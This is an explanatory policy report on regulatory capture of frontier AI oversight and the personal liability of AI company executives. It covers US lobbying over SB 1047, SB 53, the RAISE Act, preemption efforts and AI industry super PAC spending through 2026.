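# Holding the executives of frontier AI companies to account when their overseers are lobbied, funded or captured by the industry

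## What regulatory capture is, and how the law can reach an executive

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside institutions, or oversight bodies, are responsible for checking these companies. Legislatures pass the laws that bind them, agencies write and enforce detailed rules, and prosecutors bring charges. Outside evaluators and auditors test the models or examine the companies' safety claims.

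These bodies also depend on the companies. Legislators raise campaign money from industries they regulate. Agencies often learn what a new model can do from the firm that built it, and an evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. When industry influence produces policy that harms the public interest, the result is usually called regulatory capture. One proposed answer is personal liability, which places legal consequences on an individual rather than the company. A chief executive who might lose her own money or her freedom has a reason to be cautious even if the company can absorb any fine. But one of the same oversight bodies usually has to enforce that liability.

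In the United States, companies can apply pressure at several points. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes how Congress passes broad statutes, agencies turn them into specific rules, and courts interpret both. Before an agency issues a final rule, it must generally publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. Lobbying is most visible in Congress, while the comment process leaves a public record. Enforcement comes last, when an agency or a prosecutor decides whether to act on a breach, and much less of that decision is made in public.

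### Models of capture

The economic theory of capture dates from George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler, an economist, rejected the common view that governments regulate to protect the public. He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Only the state has the power to coerce, and Stigler asked what an industry would want from that power. He named cash subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. Barriers to entry are often more useful to an industry than cash, because new firms can enter and take a share of a subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

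Industries can win such favours in a democracy because a few firms share the gains while the costs are spread across many people. Stigler estimated that US oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Each refiner gained enough from its quota to fight for it, but each motorist lost so little that they had hardly any reason to find out why.

Stigler offered thin evidence for his thesis. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where railway hauls were long and trucks therefore competed less with trains, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a rival explanation: states with long hauls may have had sparse populations, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. They add that businesses have often fought costly regulation and lost. The United States also deregulated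 airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which is hard to explain if the incumbents controlled the rules. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model in which the regulator seeks support from consumers as well as from industry. His later and milder reading of Stigler, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), allows that a rule can do good overall and still favour large firms. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many smaller banks out of the market.

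Stigler's model predicts that the leading AI developers will ask for licences and other burdens that keep newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, doubts that technology firms usually behave this way. It argues that they have more often used existing rules to their advantage than sought new barriers.

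Later scholars widened the idea of capture to cover that kind of behaviour. An industry can profit from a rule its lobbyists have weakened, or from a strict rule that nobody enforces. Several models describe how an industry secures either outcome.

Information capture starts with what the regulator doesn't know. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a version in which well-resourced participants submit so much technical material that officials and public-interest groups cannot keep up. Tran and colleagues looked for traces of this in the sources cited by 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 US government proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were flooding the agencies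 with evidence, so it counts against the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. The finding does not show which comments the agencies heeded, however, and earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Citation counts also leave out what companies say in private meetings or keep to themselves.

The law professor James Kwak (2016) argues in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that an industry can obtain friendly policy through social ties and prestige. This cultural capture needs neither money nor documents. Before the 2008 financial crisis, in his account, banks persuaded their regulators that deregulation was in the public interest. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak thinks regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members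 of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. He concedes that cultural capture is very hard to prove, because any regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes to explain it.

Another route to capture is the revolving door, the movement of staff between an oversight body and the companies it oversees. It can influence officials before they change jobs, because those who hope for a post in industry have a reason not to make enemies there. Officials who do move give their new employer their contacts and their knowledge of how the rules were made. Private overseers are open to similar pressures. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes private regulators that would sell their services to AI companies, and acknowledges the risk that these regulators would help their customers cheat.

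### When influence counts as capture

Successful lobbying is not always regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. This excludes a bad law that a legislature passes through its own confusion, as well as a good law that it passes after listening to companies for months. Wei and colleagues regard some industry influence as desirable, because companies know things about their systems that officials need to hear.

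Other definitions are stricter. The historian David Moss and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, count regulation as captured only if the industry's intent and action turn it away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly. A single softened clause would not qualify. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without it. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The distinction matters for remedies because scrapping a weakly captured agency would leave the public worse off.

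All these definitions need some standard for the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for drugs or banks, where old statutes state a purpose. General-purpose AI had no such standard when Wei and colleagues did their research, and the experts they interviewed named 14 goals for its regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

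Those interviews took place in January and February 2024, and one was a group interview. Most interviewees were in the United States, and they included congressional staff, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Two experts independently cited Cédric O as an example of the revolving door. He is a former French government minister who joined the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's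 AI Act.

Most interviewees nevertheless did not believe industry had captured US AI policy at that point, though many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

This evidence comes from a small, non-random sample, taken when the US had hardly any AI rules to capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger mapping, sorts 27 mechanisms of capture but does not measure how far capture has gone.

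The interviewees said least about enforcement because nobody was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One interviewee, from a philanthropic foundation, cited Facebook as a warning because its platform had enabled racially targeted housing advertisements. This person said technology firms had sometimes been able to break long-standing rules for ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. Under the two-part test, such ignorance is capture only if the industry caused it. The difference need not matter to an executive deciding whether to break a rule, since the chance of punishment is low in both cases.

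### Why the company usually pays

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It sells the product and employs the staff, and courts generally treat what employees do in the course of their work as the company's own act. Someone injured by a product therefore normally sues the company, and the company pays. Shareholders have limited liability, meaning they can lose only what they invested. Directors and officers owe their duties mainly to the company itself, so outsiders can rarely sue them for running it badly. Under the business judgment rule, US courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest.

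This arrangement has two advantages. The company has more money than almost any employee, so victims have a better chance of compensation, and managers who faced ruin for every honest mistake would turn down useful risks. Its weakness is that the person who makes a decision may not suffer its consequences. If a company is fined for a reckless product release, the shareholders pay, perhaps years later, when the executive who ordered the release has collected a bonus and left.

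However, executives can also be liable. An officer who personally commits or directs a fraud, for instance, is liable for it alongside the company. In a civil case, an injured person, a shareholder or an agency sues for money or a court order, and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction can bring prison, but the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some agencies can also impose their own fines or ban a person from an industry. When the regulator is captured, the important difference may be who can start the case, because criminal charges normally need a public prosecutor, while a private victim can bring a civil claim if the law gives victims a right to sue.

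Most serious offences also have a mental element, the state of mind that a law requires for guilt. Suppose an executive approves the release of an AI model that then helps a criminal cause a disaster. She acted with intent if she wanted the disaster, and with knowledge if she was practically certain that it would follow. She was reckless if she was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead, and negligent if she was unaware of the risk but a careful person in her position would have noticed it. Strict liability requires no particular state of mind. The higher the requirement, the more a large organisation protects the people at its top, because warnings can stop two or three levels below the person who signs off. A few US laws remove that protection. In 2007, three executives of the drug maker Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to an offence that did not require proof that they had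 known of the wrongdoing.

Even an executive who loses a case may not have to pay. Under an indemnification agreement, the company covers its directors' and officers' legal costs and often the settlement or judgment. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, allows this if the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct served the company's interests or at least did not go against them. In a criminal case, the person must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company may generally pay the defence costs but not the damages, because the damages go to the company itself.

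Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance fills much of the remaining gap. It pays when the company cannot, most obviously in bankruptcy, and reimburses the company for what it has spent on its officers. Policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion often applies only after a final court ruling, so an executive who settles without admitting anything can stay covered. Many jurisdictions do not allow insurers to pay criminal fines. No insurer can take on an executive's prison sentence or ban from the industry, which is one reason proposals to hold executives to account emphasize these sanctions.

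### What capture does to deterrence

An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, joins the two ideas. An executive stands to gain $5 million from releasing a model early, in breach of a safety law. If the law catches up with her, the sanction is worth $100 million to her, counting fines, lost earnings and whatever she would pay to stay out of prison. Three things must happen first. Someone outside the company has to detect the breach, an agency or prosecutor has to bring a case, and a court has to convict. The chance of the sanction is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

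expected cost = detection × enforcement × conviction × sanction

Suppose that when oversight works, the probability of detection is 0.5, of enforcement 0.5 and of conviction 0.4. The combined probability is 0.10 and the expected cost is $10 million, twice the gain from an early release, so an executive who weighs only the money will wait. Now suppose that capture has cut detection to 0.2, because the company controls what evaluators see, and enforcement to 0.1, because the agency is reluctant to act. Conviction stays at 0.4. The combined probability falls to 0.008 and the expected cost to $0.8 million, which is less than the gain, so the same executive will release early.

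| Situation | Detection | Enforcement | Conviction | Chance of sanction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working oversight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | $10m |
| Captured oversight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.008 | $0.8m |
| Captured, but every case ends in conviction | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.02 | $2m |
| Captured, but detection restored | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | $2m |
| Captured, but enforcement restored | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | $4m |

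For the expected cost of a sanction to match the executive's gain, the sanction must be 125 times the gain under captured oversight, compared with ten times under working oversight. For the $5 million gain, that is $625 million, which is more than most people own and so more than a court could collect from them. Very rich founders present the same problem because they tend to have more at stake. For a founder whose shares would rise by $50 million, the sanction would have to be $6.25 billion.

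Making conviction easier does not restore deterrence either. If a legislature dropped the mental element altogether, so that every case succeeded, the expected cost would still be only $2 million, because so few cases would begin. Restoring enforcement alone comes closest to the $10 million expected under working oversight, but reaches only $4 million. Indemnification can undo deterrence even without capture. If the company and its insurer bear 90 per cent of the sanction, the $10 million falls to $1 million.

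Real executives don't decide by calculation alone. Some would give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of prison, and for them less than $625 million would be enough. Others are sure that nobody will catch them. The figures also rest on the assumption that the courts stay independent while the agencies do not.

Dickinson (2026) defends that last assumption in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that lawmakers should mostly avoid writing special rules for AI, because companies such as Google and Facebook will shape them. Lawmakers should instead rely on general tort and criminal law, he argues, which judges develop case by case. (Tort law is the part of civil law that compensates people for wrongful harm.) The gain is doubtful for criminal law, since a prosecutor still has to choose to act. Tort claims do raise the probability of enforcement, because an injured person can sue without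 waiting for an agency. But detection is still a problem, because the evidence of what an executive knew before a release sits in the company's own files, and a claimant in a US court usually has to plead a plausible case before a judge will let her demand them.

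## How AI companies lobbied over AI laws from 2024 to 2026

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report what they spend on it. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, and much of Meta's spending concerns social media. They exclude lobbying of state governments, which have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. They also don't show whether lobbying changed a law. Judging that requires comparing a bill's drafts with the companies' requests, and both are unusually well documented for California's SB 1047.

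### SB 1047 and the perjury clause

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to adopt a written plan, called a safety and security protocol, for preventing catastrophes such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the developers.

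One clause in the April 2024 text from the California Legislature (2024) applied to an individual executive. It required each developer to send the Division an annual certification that it was complying with the law, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Perjury in California means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false, so an officer who signed in good faith but was wrong would have committed no crime. A prosecutor would still have had to bring a case and prove what the officer knew.

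Anthropic (2024) asked for the perjury clause to be removed. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, the company offered to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. Its main request was to replace "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state penalises a company for an inadequate safety plan, with liability after a catastrophe. It included the perjury request among what it called minor changes, and the only reason it gave was that criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" were not essential to the bill's main objectives.

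Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's requests with his list and with the company's later account of what had stayed.

| Provision | Before August 2024 | Anthropic's request | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
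| Officer's certification | Under penalty of perjury | Remove perjury and criminal penalties | A "statement of compliance"; no new criminal liability |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished; its main tasks moved to an existing agency |
| Penalties before any harm | Available for breaches of the bill's standards | Only for a missing or misrepresented plan, or imminent catastrophe | Only for imminent risk to public safety |
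| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the plan | As requested |
| Uniform prices for computing power | Required | Delete | Deleted |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Delete | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | Kept |

The match is close, and Wiener acknowledged the connection. He told TechCrunch he believed he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). But Anthropic did not get everything. In a second letter, to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was halfway between the original and its own version. It objected that the agency which inherited the Division's tasks could now issue binding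 requirements for auditors, and that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred. It still thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

Legislators may have had reasons besides industry pressure for dropping the perjury clause. Wiener needed votes in the Assembly, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported a view that the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances there. His press release said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. Brookings (2024) also concluded that potential misrepresentations of the bill's text had influenced the final amendments. If so, the clause was dropped partly because people wrongly believed it would jail engineers for honest mistakes. Spreading that belief was also a form of influence, though no letter records it.

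I would call this clause a clear case of influence and, at most, a weak case of capture. Wei and colleagues' test has two parts. The evidence for the first, that industry influence caused the change, is good. The second, harm to the public interest, is harder to establish because, as Calvin pointed out, a false statement to a public agency remained an offence under existing law. An officer who lied would still have taken a legal risk, though a less conspicuous one. The best evidence on whether signing under threat of prosecution makes executives more careful comes from finance.

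The bill failed despite the concessions. Four days after the amendments, a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's construction. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI startups, had told Wiener that his bill would arbitrarily obstruct a competitive industry. OpenAI warned that companies might leave California, according to Fortune (2024), and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, urged a veto. The industry was divided, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) names Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, as a supporter and Meta as an opponent.

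Both houses of the California Legislature had passed the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) by 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large models. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable.

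This veto is hard to explain as simple obedience to the industry, because a law that followed Newsom's first objection would cover more developers, including the startups that Andreessen Horowitz funds. But he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he vetoed a bill that most of the organised industry opposed. Companies got the outcome they had lobbied for, though a governor worried about his state's economy might have vetoed the bill without their lobbying. Nobody can observe the harm that the bill would have prevented.

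### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then convened a working group of AI experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which he presented as enacting their recommendations. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

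SB 53 resembles the three-part law that Anthropic proposed in a July 2024 letter. Under that proposal, developers would publish a safety plan whose content the state did not dictate. Except in emergencies, the state would act before a disaster only to enforce honesty about the plan. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model. SB 53 broadly adopts the first two parts but has no special liability rule corresponding to the third, so it is less demanding of developers than what Anthropic had proposed a year earlier. It also gives companies 15 days to report most critical incidents, the period Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047.

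Anthropic supported SB 53, as did labour and civil society groups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. The changes described in the analysis dropped a requirement that companies publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Companies must instead give summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. This secrecy serves the companies, but it can also keep details of dangerous capabilities from attackers, and the record does not show which consideration led to the change.

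SB 53 as a whole is therefore a poor example of capture. California had no comparable disclosure duties before, so the law leaves the public better informed. The working group's influence, and not only lobbying, could also explain what the law contains. But someone who thinks the missing liability rule was the most important safeguard will judge the outcome differently.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in June 2025. That version allowed the attorney general to seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, a common arrangement in New York. The amended law lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

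| | First violation | Later violations |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act as signed and amended | $1 million | $3 million |

Technology trade groups had opposed the bill and would probably have wanted a tenfold cut in penalties, but the cut may instead reflect an effort to match California's law. The amendments brought much of New York's law into line with SB 53, including the maximum penalty for a first violation, so Hochul could defend the cut as consistency between two large states. That argument is weaker for penalties than for definitions or reporting forms, because a company can comply with both states' rules just as easily if one imposes larger fines. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents rather than adopting California's, so consistency did not decide every provision.

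This case comes closer to meeting the test for capture than SB 53 does. A lower fine has no evident benefit for the public, unless the higher one would have driven developers away or led them to withhold models. The remaining doubt is whether lobbying caused the reduction. The reduction also matters less in practice than it appears to, because even $30 million is a minor cost for companies that raise billions of dollars at a time. Under both versions, the company pays the fine and no officer faces a penalty.

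### A liability shield in Illinois

OpenAI went further in Illinois in 2026, when it supported SB 3444. This bill would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency.

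These conditions leave out negligence, so a careless developer could keep its protection if it had published the reports. Under the bill's threshold, 99 people injured by a negligent release could sue under the ordinary rules, but if 100 were injured, the developer could invoke the shield. Supporters can answer that damages on that scale might bankrupt a developer over a mistake, and that a shield gives companies a reason to publish the reports. OpenAI also presented the bill as a way to avoid conflicting state rules.

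Not every frontier developer has taken this view. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, so that a bad plan would increase its exposure to liability. SB 3444 would instead give much of that weight to whether the developer had published a plan. Anthropic argued that laptop makers are rightly not responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because they cannot prevent it, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse. It concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

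A bill is an attempt at influence, and it becomes a policy outcome only if a legislature enacts it. Support from OpenAI is therefore not proof of capture. If a state did enact such a shield at a developer's urging, the case for calling it capture would be stronger than for any of the changes in California or New York. It would take away the claim that injured people can bring when agencies and prosecutors fail to act. (A separate Illinois bill, SB 315, concerns outside audits.)

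### Preemption

Lobbyists who lose in one state can ask Congress to override the AI laws of every state, which is called preemption. In the first large attempt, backers put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 federal budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge them. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor an agency can preempt one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President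 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026, which claims that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

Pressure can work without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it before any court had decided the cases. The new law is based on giving notice and, in EPIC's view, removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).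 In both states, the federal executive, which would have to enforce any national law, worked against state rules.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. States would stop regulating AI development for three years, and in exchange the leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the release and a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to strike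 down state measures.

In July the same two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Generally applicable law would survive, which should still allow ordinary fraud and injury claims, including claims against executives. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

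The bill therefore passes to a different Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, although the form of any legislation was still unclear.

Preemption can weaken deterrence by reducing the number of enforcers who could act. Suppose a captured federal agency has a 0.1 probability of pursuing a given breach, and two states each have a 0.3 probability. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the three acts is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.56. If federal law bars the two states from acting, the chance falls to 0.1. The real difference is probably smaller, since the same companies lobby in every capital and one state's decision not to act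 can encourage another to do the same, but a company would still find it easier to influence one enforcer than fifty.

So far the industry has mostly failed to get what it wanted from Congress, and the moratorium's defeat counts against any claim that AI companies already control federal legislation. The executive order did become policy, and it favours the companies. But its backers can cite a motive other than industry influence, the fear that fifty sets of rules would slow the United States in its competition with China.

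### The case for listening to the companies

Companies have two good arguments for a role in writing these laws. The first is that they know more than legislators do. Anthropic told California's legislators that its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and that the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. A state office with no experience of building frontier models could easily have written worse rules and then enforced them. The testimony was useful, and the legislature could hardly have obtained it elsewhere, but Anthropic wanted fewer enforceable rules and legislators had few ways to check what it told them.

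The other argument is that complying with fifty different state laws is costly. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, made this argument at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He gave the example of online safety laws that require age checks but restrict the personal data companies would need to carry them out. He said such conflicts burden small firms most. Fiefia replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections before it displaced any.

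CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on the trade group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but those numbers cover every kind of AI law. Frontier developers face much less of a patchwork, since California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Fiefia's bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The complaint about differing state laws is therefore much weaker for the few companies that train the largest models than for those that sell AI products in many states.

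### Two ways of measuring influence

Two research groups have looked for industry influence beyond individual bills, which may be unrepresentative. Birhane and colleagues searched for the 27 capture mechanisms on their list in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common involved evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously, and using narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation".

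The number is a poor measure of how often capture happens. A quarter of the articles came from a set that the researchers had collected because it dealt with regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters, and 11 of those contained no mechanism. Recognising a mechanism also took a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, and before they settled their differences by discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Most importantly, the list includes lobbying, private meetings and exaggerated claims about a technology, which can all occur without changing any policy and count as attempts at capture under the two-part test. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, says that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts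 at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

Tran and colleagues found, by contrast, that businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations in comments to federal agencies. But in comments of equal length, the companies' trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, and government sources at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms assert their position and associations argue it in terms that agencies use. If so, a company's own comments would show only part of its influence.

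The researchers also found that companies were not especially prone to citing their own research, although studies of the food industry had led them to expect it. Just 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all self-citations, and more of these commenters were civil society groups than businesses. But when businesses did cite themselves, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

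The two studies examine different channels, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither can settle the question, as Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 shows. The letter contained hardly any academic evidence, and it went to a committee chair in a state legislature, so it would not appear in a collection of federal comments. A news report of it would count as one instance of lobbying, even though the letter preceded changes to at least five provisions of this major bill.

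### Safety rules as a barrier to rivals

Critics of Anthropic accuse it of exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain stricter rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In Stigler's theory, established firms have a motive to seek rules that burden smaller competitors, and Dickinson warns that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies that already lead it.

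The texts give this charge limited support. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, with reservations, the amended SB 1047. It already had the kind of safety plan that both bills required, and a new requirement is least burdensome for a company that already meets it. However, SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Anthropic told Newsom that the bill would affect large developers like itself while "largely exempting smaller players". A company trying to exclude startups would want a low threshold, but Anthropic's July letter had asked for a state agency to have the power to raise it. Anthropic had also asked the legislature to drop the proposed regulator, whereas in Stigler's theory incumbents want a regulator that controls entry to their industry.

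A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. The threshold exempts startups until they train a model large enough to compete at the frontier, when they must start doing compliance work that the leading companies already know how to do. This could slow a challenger a little, though any company able to spend $100 million on a single training run can afford staff to write a safety plan.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that groups other than AI companies might capture an AI regulator. It lists teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose incomes AI threatens, any of which might press a central agency to restrict the technology for their own benefit. This report's definition would not count that as regulatory capture, because the influence would come from outside the regulated industry, but the harm to the public could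 be just as large.

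## AI money in the 2026 US midterm elections

In the 2026 midterms, people and companies in the AI industry tried to influence who would be elected, as well as lobbying legislators already in office. They gave mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so they leave a better public record than private lobbying does.

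Two networks did most of the spending on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stricter safety rules and has fought efforts to override state laws.

### Who funds the two networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025, modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its lead committee collects money and passes it to two affiliates: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Another committee, Building the Future, began advertising in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

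Four people supplied nearly all of the money raised by the lead committee, Leading the Future. It had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to *Leading the Future* (2026), part of a campaign finance tracker run by the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. The committee's only contribution in the first quarter of 2026 was $25 million from an Andreessen Horowitz company, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). OpenAI itself is not among the donors. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both stress their independence from the networks, but also that OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future.

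Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, can also keep its donors secret. The nonprofit has three super PACs under it: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First, which is bipartisan.

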